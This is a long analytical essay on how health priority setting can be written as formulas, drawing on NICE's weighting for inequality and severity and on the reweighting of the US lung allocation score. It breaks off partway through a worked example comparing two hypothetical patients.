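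Companies must first assume that the losses from displaced care fall equally on all five deprivation groups, then test two less equal splits. If a treatment gains 1,000 QALYs, spread evenly, and displaces 1,000, every group breaks even when losses are equal. In the more unequal of NICE's two alternatives, the most deprived fifth bears 24% of the loss and ends up 40 QALYs worse off, while the least deprived fifth bears 16% and ends up 40 better off. A few studies suggest that deprived areas lose more, but NICE's *Health inequalities task and finish group report* (2025) considers their methods too uncertain to make this the starting assumption.

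The same report explains why NICE rejected weights. It accepts that the British public would give up some health for greater equality, but says the estimates vary too much and that it isn't clear what the surveys measure. It adds that nobody has established why such figures should guide NICE's recommendations, and that weights would build one set of preferences into the analysis and might be hard to change later. NICE's *Health Inequalities Update* (2024) had already ruled out weights in October, before the public consultation began.

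The spread of estimates is a good reason for caution. The worry about changing the weights later is a weaker one, because NICE has since replaced its entire value set for quality of life. Some consultation respondents suggested using temporary weights while researchers looked for better ones. NICE replied in its *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) that every appraisal needs values for quality of life, whereas an inequality analysis is optional. It also declined to commit to research that would produce a set of weights, so the uncertainty it cites may last a long time.

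One respondent argued that a flexible threshold is already a hidden weight. The arithmetic supports this, as it did for severity, because accepting £42,000 per QALY instead of the usual £35,000 amounts to a weight of 1.2. NICE replied that its flexibility isn't like a fixed weight, because committees also consider how certain the evidence is, which social group is involved and what causes the inequality, which vary from case to case. So the weight isn't constant, but each decision still has one, and outsiders can check it only if the committee publishes both figures.

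They may learn little, as an earlier appraisal of exa-cel shows. Exa-cel is a gene therapy for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that in the UK mainly affects people of Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi origin. The manufacturer submitted a DCEA with ε = 11, and the independent assessors preferred 3.5. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the committee used neither value. It accepted a higher cost per QALY because of health inequalities, but did not say how much higher. It recommended exa-cel only under a scheme that collects more evidence.

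The assessors, Deng, Corbett and colleagues (2023), found in *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating transfusion-dependent beta-thalassaemia* that exa-cel was poor value and would widen inequality, once they counted the care that such an expensive treatment displaces. One of them, Susan Griffin, had helped to develop distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. The manufacturer had grouped patients by how deprived their area was, which the assessors considered a highly imperfect stand-in for ethnicity, according to Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025). The committee nevertheless thought exa-cel probably reduced inequality, though it did not discuss the assessors' technical objections in detail.

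Companies have made little use of the new rules so far. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, lists two submissions that committees have considered, both with analyses from the same online tool. For pembrolizumab, a cervical cancer treatment, the committee criticised the analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality, and said this could affect the threshold. For zanidatamab, a bile duct cancer treatment, the committee found little difference between deprived and well-off areas and judged the effect negligible.

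NICE says it expected few submissions because it intended the rules for exceptional cases. Without that restriction, companies could claim that many new drugs reduce inequality, because death rates are higher in deprived groups for 31 of 34 common conditions. NICE also allows committees to lower the threshold for a treatment that increases inequality, but companies decide whether to submit an analysis. Committee members had warned beforehand that companies might submit only favourable analyses.

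### Equal error rates and equal health

Developers of machine-learning systems often define fairness differently. One common measure, equal error rates, requires a program to miss the same share of ill people in every group and wrongly flag the same share of healthy people. This measure applies to the program's predictions, while distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) is used to examine what happens to people's health afterwards.

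A hypothetical program shows how the two can diverge. It flags people for a treatment that gives each ill person one healthy year and has no effect on anyone else. Each group has 1,000 people, and the take-up rates are those for men in the bowel screening study.

| | Better-off group | Worse-off group, equal error rates | Worse-off group, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 150 | 150 |
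| Share of ill people flagged | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of healthy people wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Take-up among ill people flagged | 66% | 42% | 42% |
| Healthy years gained | 53 | 50 | 60 |

When error rates are equal across groups, the program passes the fairness test, but the health gap widens slightly. The worse-off group has more illness, yet fewer of its patients reach treatment. Lowering the cut-off for that group narrows the gap, but the program then fails the test because it misses 5% of ill people in that group and 20% in the other.

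Machine-learning fairness measures can also conflict with each other. Some developers want a flag to mean the same level of risk in every group. With equal error rates, however, 59% of the people flagged in the worse-off group are ill, compared with 47% in the better-off group, because illness is more common in the worse-off group. Equal error rates also don't measure the effect on patients whose care is displaced, and they provide little assurance of fairness if the program predicts the wrong thing, such as past spending instead of illness.

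A designer could treat equal error rates as a constraint and the EDE as the objective, but here the constraint would block the lower cut-off. Raising take-up in the worse-off group from 42% to 50% would avoid this conflict. It would also produce 60 healthy years, while keeping error rates equal and wrongly flagging 170 fewer healthy people. The enhanced letter in the bowel screening study was meant to raise take-up by more than these eight percentage points. A program that can only change cut-offs cannot raise take-up, however its designer defines fairness.

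## Principles that resist a formula, and how committees handle them

Health gain, severity and inequality can all go into an objective function once someone has chosen a measure and a weight for each. Doctors, patients and voters also care about things that are harder to express as a formula, such as rescuing a person in danger or staying with a patient whose treatment has failed. A designer can usually find some formula for these too, but each one leaves something out, and sometimes that is what people cared about.

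### The rule of rescue

The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986, after working on health technology assessments. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* explains that he had seen decision-makers accept efficiency as a reason to refuse life-improving treatments but not life-saving ones. Hadorn later used the idea to explain why Oregon's first list failed.

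The simplest formula adds a bonus, R:

score = QALYs gained + R × (1 if an identified person will soon die without treatment, otherwise 0)

*The rule of rescue* (2003) argues that measuring such a bonus would probably take two stages. A designer could value the patient's own health gain first, then ask the public how much more a rescue is worth. The harder problem is that no value of the bonus, R, seems acceptable. If R is 5 QALYs, the NHS would pay up to £125,000 extra per rescue at £25,000 per QALY, and would let someone die if the rescue cost much more. If R has no limit, a few very expensive rescues could take the whole budget.

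Health services' actual choices don't supply a usable figure. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* cites an estimate that the same money could produce 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis or 1,197 through stop-smoking campaigns, yet everyone who needs dialysis gets it. If we treat that choice as an exchange rate, one QALY from dialysis is worth about 120 from a campaign. Few supporters of dialysis would defend that number or want to use it to set the next budget.

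The word "identified" is also a problem, because a hospital database identifies every patient, so that part of the condition would always be true in a program. Being identified is also a poor moral reason for favouring a patient. Suppose an NHS panel that considers requests for individual patients funds a drug for someone it has met. A clinically identical patient whom nobody on the panel has met could fairly complain if new general criteria denied them the drug a week later.

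The same paper suggests that identified victims matter to us partly because they face a high risk of dying young, which a fair-innings weight can capture. The philosopher Bettina Schöne-Seifert objected that favouring people at high risk rewards waiting until they are in danger instead of screening them early. The paper responds by counting everyone at high risk, identified or not. This meets the objection, but such a program would fund screening as readily as rescue, so it would no longer follow a rule of rescue.

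Fair innings also can't explain why we would dig out a group of trapped elderly miners. The paper's explanation is that sudden death takes away the chance to say goodbye, settle one's affairs and come to terms with dying. An extra month is therefore worth far more to someone who has just learned that they are dying than to someone who has known for two years. A designer could give extra weight to the first few months after diagnosis, but the program would count those months without measuring what the patient could do with them.

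Australia's drug funding committee has a version of the rule that needs no value for R. It applies when four conditions all hold: there is no alternative treatment, the disease is severe and leads to early death, very few people have it, and the drug helps enough to count as a rescue. Meeting them gives the committee a reason to look beyond cost-effectiveness but doesn't oblige it to approve the drug. The rarity condition is the weakest, since a patient is in no less danger when thousands of others have the same disease. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* reports general scepticism that anyone can formulate a coherent rule of rescue for health policy. The Australian conditions work mainly because people still make the final decision.

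### Dignity and staying with a patient

If a designer represents human dignity as a finite penalty for degrading treatment, a large enough health gain would justify that treatment, which people who appeal to dignity deny. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state may not treat the passengers as mere objects, even to save others.

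Dignity therefore works better as a constraint. Sweden's dignity principle already has this form, since it bars some reasons for choosing between patients, such as their role in society. A program can enforce part of it by leaving that information out of the score, provided that no other data acts as a proxy for it. The constraint doesn't determine who should get the last bed, and it can't make staff explain a refusal honestly or stop them from asking patients to prove their worth.

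The duty not to abandon a patient depends on who is deciding. *Expensive care* describes rescue as a special obligation that health professionals owe to the particular people in their care. A doctor may owe something to a patient they have treated for three weeks that a national committee doesn't. An objective that adds up QALYs doesn't account for that relationship.

Suppose a patient on a ventilator can expect to gain 4 QALYs and a new arrival could gain 4.1. A program that recalculates every hour would move the ventilator. The designer could subtract 1 QALY from the objective for each switch, so that the ventilator moves only if the new arrival would gain more than 5. This prevents switching for small gains, but it gives the same protection to a patient whom doctors promised a week's trial of treatment and to one whose family has agreed to stop treatment tomorrow.

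A constraint fits the duty better. If doctors agree a fixed-length trial at the start, the program can leave the ventilator with the patient until the trial ends. A second constraint can guarantee pain relief and a named clinician to everyone the program turns down. NICE has a similar protection for medicines that the NHS funds provisionally while companies collect more evidence. If NICE later rejects the medicine, the refusal applies only to people who have not yet had it.

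### Responsibility and reciprocity

Some people think patients who caused their own illness should have lower priority. The best formula is probably:

score = QALYs gained × (1 − p × a)

Here a is the share of the illness that the patient's choices caused, and p is the size of the penalty. But researchers can estimate a only for groups. If smoking doubles the risk of a disease, half the cases among smokers would have happened anyway. With p at 0.4, the formula takes 20% off every smoker's score, including the half whose smoking made no difference, and no test can identify them.

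The penalty would also depend on which habits appear in medical records, and doctors record smoking and weight more often than overwork or dangerous sports. Even with perfect records, this principle would have no agreed measure, because people disagree about what counts as a choice, especially when someone became addicted at 14.

Such judgements can influence committees too. *The normative grounds for NICE decision-making* (Charlton, 2022) reviewed 29 studies and found that the cause of a disease was one of ten factors, besides cost-effectiveness, that had influenced NICE's recommendations.

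A formula can include a prediction about a patient's future behavior. A transplant team may ask whether a patient is likely to drink heavily again, because that affects how long a new liver will last. The QALY estimate already includes this risk, so subtracting more for past drinking would be punishment. A designer who wants to do that should have to defend it openly.

Reciprocity can also be written as a formula, with bonus points for people who have donated an organ. In the UK kidney score, where one point equals a day of waiting, a bonus of 1,000 points would equal about two years and nine months of waiting. It is hard to say why donating a kidney should earn that much and not twice as much. What the community owes a donor depends on what the person gave, to whom and at what risk. Israel's 2008 transplant law gives priority to people who register as donors, among others. Registering involves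 almost no sacrifice, so this part of the law is easier to defend as a way to recruit donors than as repayment.

For past living donors, strict priority works better than points. Few of them ever need a kidney, so putting them first has little effect on other patients, and nobody has to decide how many points a donation is worth. But giving the same priority to every health worker infected during an epidemic could use up the whole supply.

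### Hope and innovation

People with a fatal illness often care about the chance of a long remission, as well as the average gain. Suppose one drug gives every patient one more year in full health, while another gives a tenth of them ten years and the rest nothing. Before discounting, both gain an average of one QALY. A designer could add a term for hope:

score = average QALYs gained + H × (chance of living at least five more years)

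If H is 2, the second drug scores 1.2 and the first scores 1. Some patients would agree with that ranking, and others would much rather have the certain year. Hope also depends on what patients believe, so a measure based on their feelings would reward exaggerated claims. If two drugs cost the same, letting the patient choose makes H unnecessary, but that doesn't help a health service that can afford only one of them.

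Innovation is valuable partly because it produces information, which economists can value. Using a new drug on some patients may show whether thousands more should have it. Governments also want to support the companies that develop drugs. In *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, Charlton and DiStefano (2024) examined 20 NICE policy documents as they stood at the end of 2021 and found both aims. They argue that if innovation matters because it improves health, the QALY estimate should already include the benefit. If it matters for economic growth, promoting it can conflict with improving population health.

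The conflict arises in managed access, NICE's provisional funding, which a committee can use for up to five years when a medicine has "plausible potential" to be cost-effective. A hypothetical drug costs an extra £30,000 per patient and might gain anything from 0.4 to 1.2 QALYs, most likely 0.8. If it gains 1.2, it costs £25,000 per QALY and looks acceptable. If it gains 0.8, it costs £37,500 per QALY, and each patient treated gains 0.8 QALYs while others lose 1.2. The information gained may justify that loss, but only if the NHS is prepared to stop paying when the results disappoint. Charlton and DiStefano note how hard it is to withdraw a drug that patients have come to rely on.

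### Fair process when principles run out

People also want to hear the reasons for some decisions. A reward for every published explanation would be easy to add, but the program could earn it with text that had no influence on its choices.

Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin made reasons the centre of an approach they called accountability for reasonableness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out its four conditions:

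- Relevance: decisions rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant in the context.
- Publicity: the public can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it in light of their arguments.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

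A program can help with publicity by recording every input and weight. Relevance is harder because somebody has to judge which reasons count, and the main criticism concerns that judgement.

Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, contrast priority setting with tossing a coin. A fair toss makes either result fair because neither heads nor tails is morally better. In health care some outcomes are better than others, so a committee could follow every step and still decide unjustly. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, adds that the procedural approach allows individuals to be sacrificed for groups on grounds of cost-effectiveness and leaves conflicts between values to intuition. Nunes and Rego (2013), in *Priority Setting in Health Care*, also doubt that a legitimate process is enough for fairness. They propose a mathematical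 "equal opportunity function" to rank needs, but this reopens the dispute over which principles the function should contain.

Daniels argues that a fair process is needed "in the absence of consensus on distribution principles" (quoted in *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*). He and Sabin didn't mean this process to replace principles. They expected published decisions to build up like case law, so that a committee that funded one drug would have to fund a similar one or explain the difference.

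This is a good defence of having a process, since the critics have no agreed set of principles to replace it with, but it doesn't show that the results are just. Charlton and DiStefano suggest testing whether an agency's rules and decisions are consistent. A consistent agency can still be wrong, but persistent contradictions suggest a problem. NICE's policy documents contained several. For example, under the end-of-life rule then in force, cancer patients with 23 months to live could get extra weight, while similar patients with 25 months could not.

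### From evidence to judgement at NICE

Treatment B, the invented drug for very ill patients, shows how a NICE appraisal proceeds. The company submits trial results and a model, which estimates a gain of 1.0 QALY for an extra £30,000. An outside assessment group checks the model. Suppose the group thinks the benefit fades faster than the company assumed and estimates a gain of only 0.6 QALYs, which raises the cost to £50,000 per QALY.

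The committee hears from clinicians and patients, then decides which assumptions to accept. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), which is based on what drug companies told their trade association, reports that the committee's figure was closer to the assessors' than to the company's in 46 of the 78 appraisals where this was clear. Suppose the same happens here and the committee accepts 0.6.

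B's patients have lost 96% of their remaining health, so their QALYs get a weight of 1.7. The gain becomes 1.02 weighted QALYs, at about £29,400 each. NICE asks committees to look at net health benefit in four ways:

| | At £25,000 per QALY | At £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Without the severity weight | −0.60 | −0.26 |
| With the severity weight | −0.18 | +0.16 |

Committees use judgment as well as the cost per QALY to decide whether to recommend a treatment. A committee normally recommends a treatment that costs less than £25,000 per QALY, provided it trusts the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must explicitly consider how certain the estimate is, whether the treatment affects health inequalities, and whether the treatment has benefits that QALYs don't measure. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case to recommend the treatment.

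If B were a tablet that replaced a weekly hospital infusion and saved families long journeys, the committee might count this as an uncaptured benefit, accept a figure near the top of the range and recommend the drug. If it doubted the trial, it might accept only £25,000 and reject the drug, or offer managed access. Two reasonable committees could reach different decisions without either making an arithmetic error.

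Companies rarely persuade committees to count wider benefits. The ABPI found that committees accepted benefits to society in only two of 112 appraisals, and then only partially. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, by Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues, covers 53 appraisals from the year before the range rose in April 2026. Committees usually described the most they would pay in phrases such as "around £20,000" or "towards the upper end of the range".

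NICE appraises drugs for a few severe and very rare diseases in a separate programme, where the threshold ranges from £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. A drug that gains each patient 20 QALYs for an extra £4 million costs £200,000 per QALY. The programme gives extra weight to large gains and would count those QALYs double, which lowers the cost to £100,000 per weighted QALY. If the health service gains one QALY for every £25,000 it spends elsewhere, treating one patient with this drug displaces 160 QALYs. NICE recommended all of the first 13 drugs appraised under this programme.

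NICE attributes the higher range to the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for so few patients. That difficulty explains why the drugs are expensive, but not why the NHS should pay more per QALY for a patient with a rare disease than for an equally ill patient with a common one. Even the highest severity weight, 1.7, raises the top of the normal range to the equivalent of only £59,500 per QALY. Charlton and DiStefano also find the programme hard to reconcile with NICE's statement that it cannot apply the rule of rescue. Whatever the motive, the NHS pays very high prices under the programme to help small groups of severely ill patients, and the patients who lose care as a result are unknown.

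### Where other countries put the judgement

In Norway, the chief executives of the four regional health authorities decide on new hospital drugs after the national medicines agency has assessed the evidence. They run the hospitals that will have to pay, so opportunity cost is less abstract to them than to an outside committee. The drawback is that they also have a budget to protect.

In Sweden, the board of the agency that subsidises prescription drugs applies the country's three principles, and companies can challenge unfavourable decisions in court. At the Dutch National Health Care Institute, one group of advisers reviews the scientific evidence and another discusses in public whether there are social reasons to depart from the cost-effectiveness result. The health minister makes the final decision on the most expensive hospital drugs.

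Germany's usual procedure avoids putting a price on a QALY. A scientific institute, IQWiG, normally assesses how much better a new drug is than existing treatment. The Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and insurers have votes, then grades the added benefit on a scale that includes "major", "considerable" and "minor". Insurers negotiate the price with the company. That negotiation implicitly sets an exchange rate between health and money, so no committee has to state one.

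Germany also has an exception for individuals. In 2005 its constitutional court ruled that public insurers may have to pay for an unproven treatment when someone has a life-threatening illness, no accepted treatment exists and there is some real prospect of benefit. Parliament later put the rule into law. The rule allows for rescue and hope without assigning a weight to either, though someone still has to decide whether the prospect of benefit is real.

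### How consistent committees are

Judgement is worth less if the result depends on which committee reviews a drug. In *The Alphabet Lottery* (2019), Macaulay, Liu and colleagues compared 298 NICE decisions from 2009 to 2018. Committee A fully recommended 68% of treatments and committee D only 39%, but committee D more often approved a treatment for a narrower group of patients. With those approvals included, the rates were 85% for A and B, 86% for C and 76% for D, and the differences were not statistically significant.

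Recommendations may also depend on who assesses the evidence. In *Review of possible causes of variation*, the share of full recommendations ranged from 43.8% to 66.7% across the outside groups that reviewed the evidence. Some of those groups handled very few appraisals, and outright rejections were uncommon.

More recent evidence is mixed. Kievit and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, found no clear differences between committees in the costs they would accept. The ABPI, whose members would benefit from more generous committees, thinks committees differ in how they handle uncertainty and doubts that the mix of drugs fully explains the differences. The most direct test would be to give two committees the same evidence, which none of these studies did. Their results suggest that committees are fairly consistent about whether any patients get a drug and less consistent about how many do.

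Past decisions can also show how closely committees follow cost-effectiveness estimates. Dakin (2013) set out to "reveal" the implicit weights in NICE's decisions. According to Charlton's review, a later study by Dakin and colleagues estimated that a treatment had a 75% chance of approval at £27,000 per QALY, 50% at £40,000 and 25% at £52,000. The official range was then £20,000 to £30,000. Such a gradual decline could mean that committees were carefully weighing other factors or that they treated similar drugs differently, and the percentages alone can't show which.

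### Written rules and discretion

The case for an explicit formula is that it treats like cases alike and lets outsiders find its mistakes. Committees' judgement can drift without anyone announcing a change. Research that the ABPI commissioned estimated that the average cost per QALY committees would accept fell from £27,065 in 2010–15 to £24,427 in 2022–24, though the official range did not change. If committees had used a written weight, someone would have had to change it to produce that fall.

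But written rules don't guarantee discipline. Charlton (2019) found in *NICE and Fair* that NICE's approach became more formal between 1999 and 2018 while its commitment to opportunity cost weakened, partly because it came to require less evidence for new treatments. Formal exceptions can make it easier to spend more on favoured groups, but no exception protects the patients who lose care as a result.

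A committee's figure can also be changed later without regard to the reasons for it. When its cost-effectiveness range was about to rise, NICE planned to add £5,000 automatically to the maximum that committees had set in some unfinished appraisals. If a committee had settled on £22,000 because it distrusted a trial, its limit would rise to £27,000 even though the trial evidence was no better. This approach was quick and treated companies equally, but it applied a formula to a judgement about one drug.

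A system can combine the two by applying written criteria to ordinary cases and sending unusual ones to people. The UK does this for liver transplants. When a patient doesn't meet the national criteria for joining the waiting list, the transplant centre can appeal to a panel of all seven centres. The other six vote, and an adult's appeal normally succeeds if at least four agree. The panel's own rules require the patient to have a better than even chance of living five years after the transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also either face a one-year risk of death above 9% without the transplant or have a poor quality of life that it should improve.

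The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020 and approved 128. Of the 95 adults who then got a liver, 98% were alive after a year and 90% after five, so the ordinary criteria had been excluding people who could do very well. Approval only puts a patient on the list, where the usual allocation rules apply, so the panel can correct the criteria without choosing who gets each liver. The panel can help only patients whose doctors recognise that the criteria don't fit and decide to appeal.

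## Combining several principles into one score

Even ordinary cases usually involve several principles. Someone waiting for new lungs may be close to death, likely to live for years after a transplant, hard to match, and a thousand miles from the donor. A program has to combine all of this into a single rank. Designers can do this in several ways, each of which handles trade-offs differently.

### Four methods with one budget

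Suppose a fund can treat 100 patients, and at least 100 are waiting for each of treatments A and B from the running example. The two cost the same. A adds 1.5 QALYs per patient, while B adds 1.0 for people who are much more severely ill.

| Rule | Patients treated with A | Patients treated with B | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most QALYs | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Weighted sum, with B's QALYs multiplied by 1.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
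| Strict precedence for the most severely ill | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Constraint: as many of B's patients as possible, but at least 130 QALYs in total | 60 | 40 | 130 |
| Reserved share: 20 places for B, the rest by QALYs | 80 | 20 | 140 |

A designer who uses a weighted sum assumes that the same exchange rate applies to the first patient and the hundredth. The whole fund goes to B if the weight is above 1.5 and to A if it is below. No weight makes splitting the fund score strictly best, although many people would want a split.

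Strict precedence gives the same result here as the weight of 1.7, but it would give that result even if B gained only 0.01 QALYs. A designer who uses it assumes that no benefit under a lower principle can make up for any loss under a higher one. Lung allocation in the United States used to treat distance this way, offering lungs to everyone suitable within 250 nautical miles before anyone farther away. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, point out that a patient 248 miles away therefore came before a more urgent patient 252 miles away.

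With a constraint, the exchange rate changes abruptly at the limit. This program accepts any loss of health to treat more of B's patients while the total is above 130 QALYs, and accepts no further loss at 130. The limit still implies an exchange rate, since raising it by one QALY would mean treating two fewer of B's patients, or ten fewer if B gained 1.4 QALYs instead of 1.0. A designer who sets only the limit may never notice this rate.

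Constraints can also make it worthwhile to join a scheme. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, because an organ that suits nobody nearby may suit someone elsewhere. But if the program counts every patient equally, it may take so many organs from a region with plenty of donors that the region's own patients would do better on a separate list. Okada adds the condition that no region may lose by joining, then gives a procedure for adjusting priorities until the condition very nearly holds. The designer still ends up with priority weights, but derives them from the constraint.

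When a program reserves a share of places for a group, the result depends on which places it fills first. Suppose a hospital reserves three of ten ventilators for health workers, and four of the ten highest-scoring patients are health workers, three of them in the top seven. If the program fills the reserved places first, the three highest-scoring health workers take them and the fourth gets an open place, for a total of four, the same as with no reservation. If it fills the seven open places first, three health workers get those and three more get the reserved places, for a total of six. The designer therefore has to specify the order as well as the quota. The designer also assumes that health workers deserve extra help up to the quota and none beyond it.

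### What the lung score contains

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) supervises it. Before 2005, lung patients earned priority by waiting, so doctors put them on the list early in their illness to build up points (Organ Donation Alliance, 2024). The Lung Allocation Score then replaced waiting time with two predictions: survival over a year without a transplant and survival over the year after one. It gave the first twice the weight of the second and kept the geographic circles.

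In March 2023, OPTN replaced both the old score and the circles with the lung Composite Allocation Score, a weighted sum of ratings that each run from 0 to 1, with a maximum total of 100 points.

The table shows the original weights and the ones that have applied since May 2026, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

| Attribute | What earns points | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
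|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Low expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Post-transplant outcome | High expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, antibodies or height that few donors match | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

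The score brings together principles that philosophers usually discuss separately. Waiting-list survival represents priority for the sickest, and post-transplant outcome represents total benefit. Patient access combines a preference for the young, worth 20 of the original 25 points, with reciprocity towards living donors, worth the other five. The biology points compensate people for bad luck in matching. (The UK's liver score works differently, ranking most patients by one predicted quantity, the survival a transplant would add.)

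Each term in the score depends on its rating scale as well as its weight. The scale converts a patient's circumstances into a number between 0 and 1. For age, patients under 18 get all the available points, 18.9 under the current weights, and adults get none. OPTN rates waiting-list survival on a curve. If a curve gives a patient halfway along it 0.2 instead of 0.5, the term mainly benefits the very sickest patients, even though its weight is unchanged.

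Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a principle's influence also depends on how much the candidates' ratings vary. If the leading candidates for a lung all have outcome ratings between 0.45 and 0.55, a weight of 25 on outcome can separate them by at most 2.5 points. If their distance ratings run from 0 to 1, a weight of 10 on distance can separate them by up to 10 points.

### How OPTN chose the weights

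To learn weights from survey choices, OPTN ran several rounds of exercises in which people involved in lung transplantation compared the attributes. The results settled the weights for biology and patient access. The lung committee wanted more evidence before fixing the other three weights, so Valapour and colleagues simulated six combinations of weights using the records of people on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Three combinations weighted waiting-list survival and post-transplant outcome equally, and the other three gave waiting-list survival twice the weight of post-transplant outcome.

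| Weight on placement | Simulated waiting-list deaths, equal weights | Simulated waiting-list deaths, double weight on waiting-list survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

Under the old rules, there were 435 deaths over the same two years. The number of transplants hardly changed, at 5,056 under the old rules and between 5,064 and 5,102 under the new ones, so the difference in deaths came from who received the lungs.

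OPTN gave equal weight to waiting-list survival and post-transplant survival, and 10% to placement. In the simulation, doubling the weight on waiting-list survival led to 29 fewer deaths on the list, but equal weighting gave more transplants to people likely to live longest afterwards. The simulation measured the difference in waiting-list deaths better than any gain in post-transplant survival, because it followed recipients for only two years and the outcome term covers five. Two-year survival was similar in all six versions.

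The outcome term also brings age into the score. In the simulations, the share of transplants going to people aged 65 or over fell from 36% to 30–33%, although deaths on the waiting list fell in every age group.

### Blood type O

The results since March 2023 have mostly been good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. Access seems to have improved for short patients and women. Patients with blood type O still have worse access than others, and lungs now travel farther.

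The designers had expected type O patients to gain. These patients can receive only type O lungs, which suit patients of every blood type, so they face more competition. The simulations predicted that their transplant rate would rise from 1.54 per patient-year to at least 1.84. Instead, it fell soon after the launch. Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution of the network, explains in a public comment to OPTN that the old rules had offered lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new score dropped that rule, and the simulations had underestimated how much it mattered.

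OPTN corrected the scale in September 2023 by giving type O patients the full five points available for blood type. Their transplant rate improved, but the lung committee thought they needed more help. In October 2025, OPTN (2025) recorded a plan to change the blood-type points again, after simulations in which a higher weight narrowed the gap without affecting total waiting-list deaths or median travel distance. A month later, OPTN's Board reduced the weight on blood type.

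### The emergency change

The Board was trying to solve a different problem. Local organ procurement organisations are supposed to offer each organ to patients in list order, but they sometimes skip people, often because the organ may go to waste while they work down the list. HRSA found that these out-of-sequence offers increased after the lung score began. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

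HRSA's explanation was that the score had made the lists harder to work through, because patients near the top could now be at hospitals all over the country. At the lung committee's meeting on 17 November 2025, HRSA's representative said that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and much less in the West. The representative also argued that allocation should be orderly instead of arbitrary, and that skipping patients exposed the network to lawsuits, which diverted money from patient care.

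According to OPTN (2025), the committee had already suggested looking for a policy that put fewer hospitals at the top of each list "while not increasing patient deaths on the waitlist". This makes deaths a constraint. The Board wanted a proposal by 20 November, so the committee had to compare a few ready-made options, which combined higher placement weights with different scales for turning distance into points. With a 15% weight and a scale that fell to a quarter of the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, lungs travelled about 100 miles less, and the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on a list fell from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

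Some members doubted that distance was the real problem. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each patient, so working through 20 patients can take 11 hours whatever the distance. A representative of the national transplant registry warned that short patients and those with type O blood might lose access, and that more weight on efficiency could even increase out-of-sequence offers as hospitals tried to compensate.

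Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged while they monitored the trend, and none voted to change it. When asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change, nine chose the one that gave placement a 15% weight and three abstained. OPTN (2025) reports that three days later the Board voted 30 to 2 for emergency action, raising the weight on placement from 10% to 15% and reducing every other weight in the score proportionally.

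By then, out-of-sequence offers of lungs had already fallen nearly to their level before the 2023 score, with no change to the weights. The Board discussed whether the improvement would last once people stopped watching so closely. This worry was reasonable, but it was also a reason to enforce the existing rules for longer before changing who gets lungs. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, whose members treat these patients, strongly opposed the change. ISHLT (2026) points out that out-of-sequence offers of livers and kidneys also increased when those organs began to travel more widely, although neither had a composite score.

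Patients objected to both the policy and the way the Board adopted it. In a letter that 17 other patient groups supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the Board had overruled its own experts without consulting patients, and said modelling showed that the change would reduce waiting-list survival. That claim is too strong for the 15% option, because the simulated increase in deaths could have been due to chance. But the small size of the increase isn't reassuring either. The registry's representative noted that waiting-list deaths are too rare to reveal harm quickly, and that patients who wait longer may reach surgery in worse condition without adding to the death count.

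The change took effect in May 2026, and OPTN accepted public comments on it from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). One commenter said the change had moved their son-in-law, who had been waiting 17 months for two lungs, down the list. In June a Board member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence offers by organ, to help judge whether the emergency action was working, but HRSA was still developing them (OPTN, 2026). The Board's agenda for 20 August included a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, due to go to public comment in September, but no vote on the lung score (OPTN, 2026). The emergency weights expire in May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them first.

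### What five points can do

Two hypothetical patients, P and Q, show how the new weights can reverse a ranking. P is more urgent and harder to match, while Q is closer to the donor. Neither is a child or a past donor.

| Attribute | P's rating | Q's rating | P's points, old weights | Q's points, old weights | P's points, new weights | Q's points, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 0.6 | 0.45 | 15 | 11.25 | 14.17 | 10.63 |
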